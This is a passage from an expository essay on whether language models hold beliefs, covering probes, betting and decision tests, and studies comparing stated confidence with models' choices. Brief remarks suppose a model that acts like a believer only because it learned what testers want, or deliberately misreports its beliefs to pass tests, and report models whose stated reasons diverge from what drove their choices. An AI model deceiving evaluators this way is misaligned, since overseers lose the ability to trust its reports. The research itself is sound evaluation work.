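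| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes | yes |

A linear probe can only multiply the two signals by weights a and b, add the results and compare the total with a threshold t. To get the first and last rows right, a and b must each be above t. To get the second row right, t must be above zero. But then a + b is also above t, so the probe wrongly classifies the third sentence as true. If a linear probe gets all four right, as Poulis and colleagues' did in the middle layers, the model must already have combined the two signals. Their probe had trained only on sentences without "not", so it hadn't learned how to treat the word.

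This doesn't show that the model has a structure with Paris and France as parts. Whether it needs one to have the belief depends on what propositions are. Tsvetkov assumes that they have concepts as parts. On Hoek's account, a proposition is instead a way of dividing up the possibilities, so what the model believes depends on which possibilities it treats as ruled out. If Hoek is right, Tsvetkov's objection does little to weaken the case for belief.

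Tsvetkov also considers the reply that describing a model in terms of propositions is useful even if the model contains none. She doubts that such a description would predict anything that a description in terms of tagged concepts would miss. It probably would for a user, because "the model believes that the office is in Vadsø" suggests how the model will handle a request to post a letter, which a list of tags doesn't do.

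### Why a probe needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods like these are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers start from behaviour. Their main worry is about a state that philosophers call acceptance. A traveller who doubts that the county offices are in Vadsø may still take it for granted while planning her route, because she needs a destination to plan for. What she accepts guides her plans and fits with the rest of them, so a corresponding state in a model could do well on all four criteria. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across practical situations. A probe that sorts isolated sentences can't reveal this difference, and it can't easily show whether a model has different beliefs in different contexts, as Elga and Rayo's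 witness seemed to.

Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. Probes for Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether the labels were "black" and "white" or "mine" and "theirs". They propose that researchers observe a model in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and earlier messages, before looking for mechanisms. They draw on an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and adjust the field when they meet another fish so that the two don't interfere. Scientists studied this response with signals that covered a fish's whole body, until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. Testing those led them to a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

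Herrmann and Levinstein give the opposite advice, because they think researchers have little model behaviour to study but complete access to the model's internals. That description suited the chatbots of 2024 better than current models that search the web and carry out long tasks. Even with more behaviour to study, researchers still need to look inside. A model that has learned what its testers want might act like a believer in every situation they think of, and its answers would then be poor evidence of what it takes to be true. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth doing, so the disagreement is mostly about where to begin.

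A tester could use a probe in the varied situations they recommend, although they rightly say that designing the data would be a research project in itself. The tester could give a model the same evidence about Finnmark in two sets of conversations, one where a mistake about the offices would waste a stamp and one where it would lose someone a court case. Running the probe on sentences about unrelated facts would show how much the change of setting affects it. If the model answers more cautiously while the probe's output for Vadsø stays the same, the model seems to hold the belief and to be handling it with care. If the output falls as the stakes rise, the model may only have been taking Vadsø for granted.

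## Checking whether the answer guides decisions

Someone who believes that the Finnmark county offices are in Vadsø will address a letter there without looking up the town, and will turn down a cheap flight to Kirkenes when they need to visit the offices. People attribute beliefs mainly to explain behaviour like this. If a model answers "Vadsø" when asked where the offices are, but that information affects nothing else it does, the answer is weak evidence of belief, because a printed list of questions and answers could contain the same reply.

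Most experiments on whether a model's answers guide its decisions use uncertain yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is ill. A tester can run this kind of experiment in four steps.

1. Ask the model how likely something is, several times in new conversations, and take the average.
2. In other conversations, offer choices where the best option depends on how likely it is.
3. Vary the stakes, and describe the same stakes in different ways.
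4. Check whether the choices fit the stated probability and each other.

As with reversed questions, the conversations have to be separate so that the model can't work out the choice from its own earlier text.

### What a credence of 0.25 should lead to

Suppose a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease is 0.25. A tester offers it a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. At credence p the expected gain is

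p × r − (1 − p),

which is zero when p = 1/(r + 1). An agent that cares only about its average score should accept the bet if its credence is above this threshold.

| Points won if the patient has the disease | Threshold | Expected gain at a credence of 0.25 | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.25 | refuse |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | accept |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.50 | accept |
| 19 | 0.05 | 4.00 | accept |

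A model that accepts a bet on its answer at 4 to 1 but refuses it at 2 to 1 is acting as if its credence were between 0.20 and 0.33. If it had reported a probability of 0.60, its choices would be inconsistent with that report, unless it is risk-averse.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) generates bets, insurance policies, contracts and other decisions from a single probability threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, for example, insurance that costs 100 and pays out 500 is worth buying if the probability of a payout is above 0.20. A believer who cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at the same credence in every decision generated from that threshold.

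### One number behind sixteen replies

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a hidden degree of belief about each case, a single number between 0 and 1, and that every reply reflects it imperfectly. They infer this number from some of the replies and use it to predict the rest. These predictions would fail if the replies were unrelated.

They used 500 cases from each of three subjects:

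- patients from a US health survey, who may have chronic kidney disease
- games of Werewolf, where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf
- social science experiments, where the model has to forecast whether one condition produced a higher average result than another

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model estimated how likely the thing was, as a number, on a five-point scale, or by choosing between ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these contained only the decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 added a threshold, a bet, or how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other, each at the four levels in the table above. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

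The method needs a restriction on how the hidden number relates to the replies, because a single number can encode anything. Its digits could simply list 16 unrelated replies. As Wilder points out elsewhere, any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so predicting a system's behaviour isn't enough to show that it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore require the probability of choosing an option to rise with the hidden number. If z is the hidden number and P is the probability that the model recommends screening, then

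log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z)), with b above zero.

The values of a and b can differ between prompts but are the same for all patients. This rules out a "belief" that leads the model to screen patients at 0.10 and 0.60 but not at 0.30. Allowing a more flexible curve, or two hidden numbers instead of one, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

The main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, whether the researchers predicted decisions from probability judgments or the reverse. The predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the replies. Both figures were much lower for the weaker models.

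Smolin and Wilder then used the method to predict kinds of decisions it hadn't been fitted to. For example, they fitted it to stated thresholds and relative costs and predicted bets, or fitted it to two of the subjects and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1, and the predictions still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. This result is expected if the model applies one estimate to different decisions and hard to explain if each reply is tied to its own prompt. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

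The weaker models also switched at different points when the same stakes were described differently, often needing a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds among the three models Smolin and Wilder show in detail. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Someone can likewise be more worried about one patient than another without having a percentage in mind for either.

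For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other replies combined. A tester with a strong model can therefore skip most of the 16 prompts, after first checking on a few cases that this holds.

This is the best behavioural evidence that current models have degrees of belief, but the design doesn't establish where the consistency comes from. Every prompt described the case in full and told the model to reason before answering, so the model may have made a new estimate each time. A doctor with no memory who read the same file 16 times might also give 16 consistent replies. We could still say that the doctor believes the patient is probably ill, but the replies would be evidence of a stable way of judging the file, not of a belief the doctor held before reading it. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all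 their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist who accepted the results would have little reason to deny this.

### How far the reasoning decides the belief

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's degree of belief depends on what it happens to write while reasoning. For 30 cases from each subject, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning, without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 probabilities per case, or 750 for each model in each subject.

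About half of the variance in the model's probabilities within a case came from which reasoning it had written first. After one piece of reasoning it might give probabilities near 0.30, and after another near 0.50. If the reasoning made no difference, two probabilities that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than two that followed different reasoning.

The model's probability judgments and decisions also predicted each other better when both followed the same text. They still predicted each other somewhat when they followed different texts about the same case, presumably because all instances of a model share what it learned in training. So a probability the model gives in one conversation is only a rough guide to what it will do in another, even when both conversations start from the same facts.

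*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports similar changes during reasoning in agents that had to move up, down, left or right. They switched their preferred move six times on average before settling on one. Their initial preferences also mattered: when an agent ended up moving right, it had given that move an average probability of 0.66 before it began to reason.

### Bets on the wrong side

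Earlier results gave much less support to the view that models believe their answers. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured the probability that seven models assigned to each event, then showed the models a market probability and asked them to bet. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

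If a model puts the probability of an event at 0.55 and the market puts it at 0.45, the model should bet on "yes". No model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they seemed to understand the task. The models' bets were also fairly consistent, mostly staying on the same side when the instructions changed what the model should maximise.

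Smolin and Wilder's results probably differ partly because their models included much more capable ones, and consistency rose with capability. The two tests also measure different things. Concordance depends on whether the cases come in the right order, and each prompt can have its own threshold, so a model that bet only at unusually good odds could still score well. Pal and colleagues compare the bet with the market price, so a small change in the model's probability can put it on the wrong side. If the price is 0.45, a model that gives 0.47 in one conversation and 0.43 in another will seem to bet against its belief, although the belief has hardly changed.

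The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate before betting and allowed it to reason, but one of the two measures of its belief came from the probability of a single token, "T" or "F", with no reasoning. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with shared reasoning suggests that this could make a large difference. Seeing the market price is a less convincing explanation, because it could reasonably pull the model's estimate towards the price, which would make the bet smaller, but not past the price.

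Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. Their methods may not measure the confidence the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence. They think both probably contribute. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second explanation less likely for the strongest recent models, at least when the prompt contains the evidence.

### When a decision carries more information than the report

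A model's choices can also reveal information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They asked the model for a probability in one conversation, and in another let it diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout.

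As an invented example, suppose a model reports a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the condition in only 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have it, and only 10 of the other 50 do, the model's decisions distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. The decisions must therefore depend on something besides the reported probability. The tester can conclude this without knowing how the model weighs false positives against missed diagnoses. A model that diagnoses at a low probability and one that requires a high probability should both pass if they act on the probability they report.

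All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the reported probability was often missing only a little information. Yamin and colleagues trained a program to use the reported probability to predict who had the condition, then added the model's decision as an input. On average, adding the decision reduced the program's error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

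The researchers also tested whether choices shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Results in six more were compatible with either a shift in the right direction or no shift, and one combination, Llama on the fever cases, went against the pattern. Both tests are necessary. A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would pass the test for missing information, because its decisions would contain no information about the patient.

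Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as putting Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use into practice. They point out that passing means only that the tests failed to refute the reported belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The two research teams' conclusions are closer than they first appear. Yamin and colleagues found that one report contains almost everything relevant, so it is a good but incomplete measure of what the model acts on. Smolin and Wilder made a similar check on their hidden number, which draws on all 16 replies, and found that highly capable models averaged violations of less than 5% on their measure.

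A model's reported probabilities don't have to be coherent for it to act on them, either. In Yamin and colleagues' study, the models that did well on the decision tests weren't always the ones with the most coherent probabilities. Incoherence may also do little harm in practice. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) calculated how much a clever opponent could win by betting against GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. The profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% in only six of 100 cases. This suggests that a model's credences can often break the rules of probability without being useless as a guide to action.

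### Choices and the reasons a model gives for them

A tester could save effort by asking the model what its decision depended on, if such explanations were reliable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested how reliable they are. Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, with each option rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without extended reasoning.

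Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on 100 new problems. But the attribute the model named as most important was the most important one according to the weights only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when two attributes mattered about equally (42% of cases) than when one clearly dominated (11%).

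In 314 cases, the attribute the model named differed from the one identified from the weights, which were based on its past choices. Removing the attribute identified from the weights from the description changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. So the model's past choices were usually a better guide to what its decision depended on than its own explanation.

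Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel, and claim only a weak form of it. The word "belief" may still be misleading. The prompt gave the model every rating, so the only thing it could get right or wrong was how much each attribute mattered. The weights are therefore closer to priorities than to beliefs about facts. This also makes the result compatible with the more favourable ones, since a model's stated probabilities may be accurate even if its explanations of its choices are poor.

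### From yes-or-no matters to remembered answers

None of these experiments shows that a model believes a remembered answer to a wh-question. In the medical and Werewolf cases, the prompt supplied both the proposition and the evidence, so the model only had to judge how likely the proposition was. By contrast, to post a letter to the Finnmark county administration, a model has to notice that it needs the name of a town, recall "Vadsø" and use it. A model could judge patients very well from their records and still have only a tied answer about Finnmark.

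*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model believes what it answers, because its models had to produce their own answers. The questions came from three sets, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 when λ is 10 and 0.99 when λ is 100.

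The models kept answering almost every question, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, but its decisions to answer or decline fitted its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's decisions did so 40% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the rule to the models' stated confidence, losses fell sharply, which shows that the confidence scores contained useful information the models weren't using.

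This is strong evidence that the models' stated confidence doesn't control whether they answer. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a student who guesses in an exam that penalises mistakes may still believe her other answers. Developers may also have trained the models to answer whenever they can. The models only had to decide whether to answer the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether an answer would guide their behaviour elsewhere.

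Pal and colleagues examined another decision about remembered answers, whether to keep an answer when a user objects. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, GPT-4o was more likely to keep answers it was more confident in (rank correlation 0.76). For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities. By the second measure, Llama was more likely to give up the answers it was more confident in. Because the choice of measure can reverse the result, a tester should use more than one measure of confidence before concluding that a model ignores its own beliefs.

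They also gave models trivia questions, let them search for the answers, and found that their decisions to search didn't always match their confidence. A tester can adapt this for Finnmark by asking the model to address a letter to the county administration, without asking where its offices are. The model loses 1 point if it searches first and 20 points if it addresses the letter to the wrong town. Searching is worthwhile if 20 × (1 − c) is more than 1, where c is the model's credence in its own answer, so it should search only if c is below 0.95. Raising the penalty for a mistake to 1,000 points moves the threshold to 0.999.

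A model that believes the offices are in Vadsø should write that on the envelope without searching when a mistake would matter little, but may reasonably check when a mistake would be serious. It should also search more readily for towns it is less sure of. If it searches every time, the tester can't tell what it believed beforehand. If it never searches and writes "Kirkenes", its correct answer to the direct question didn't guide what it did.
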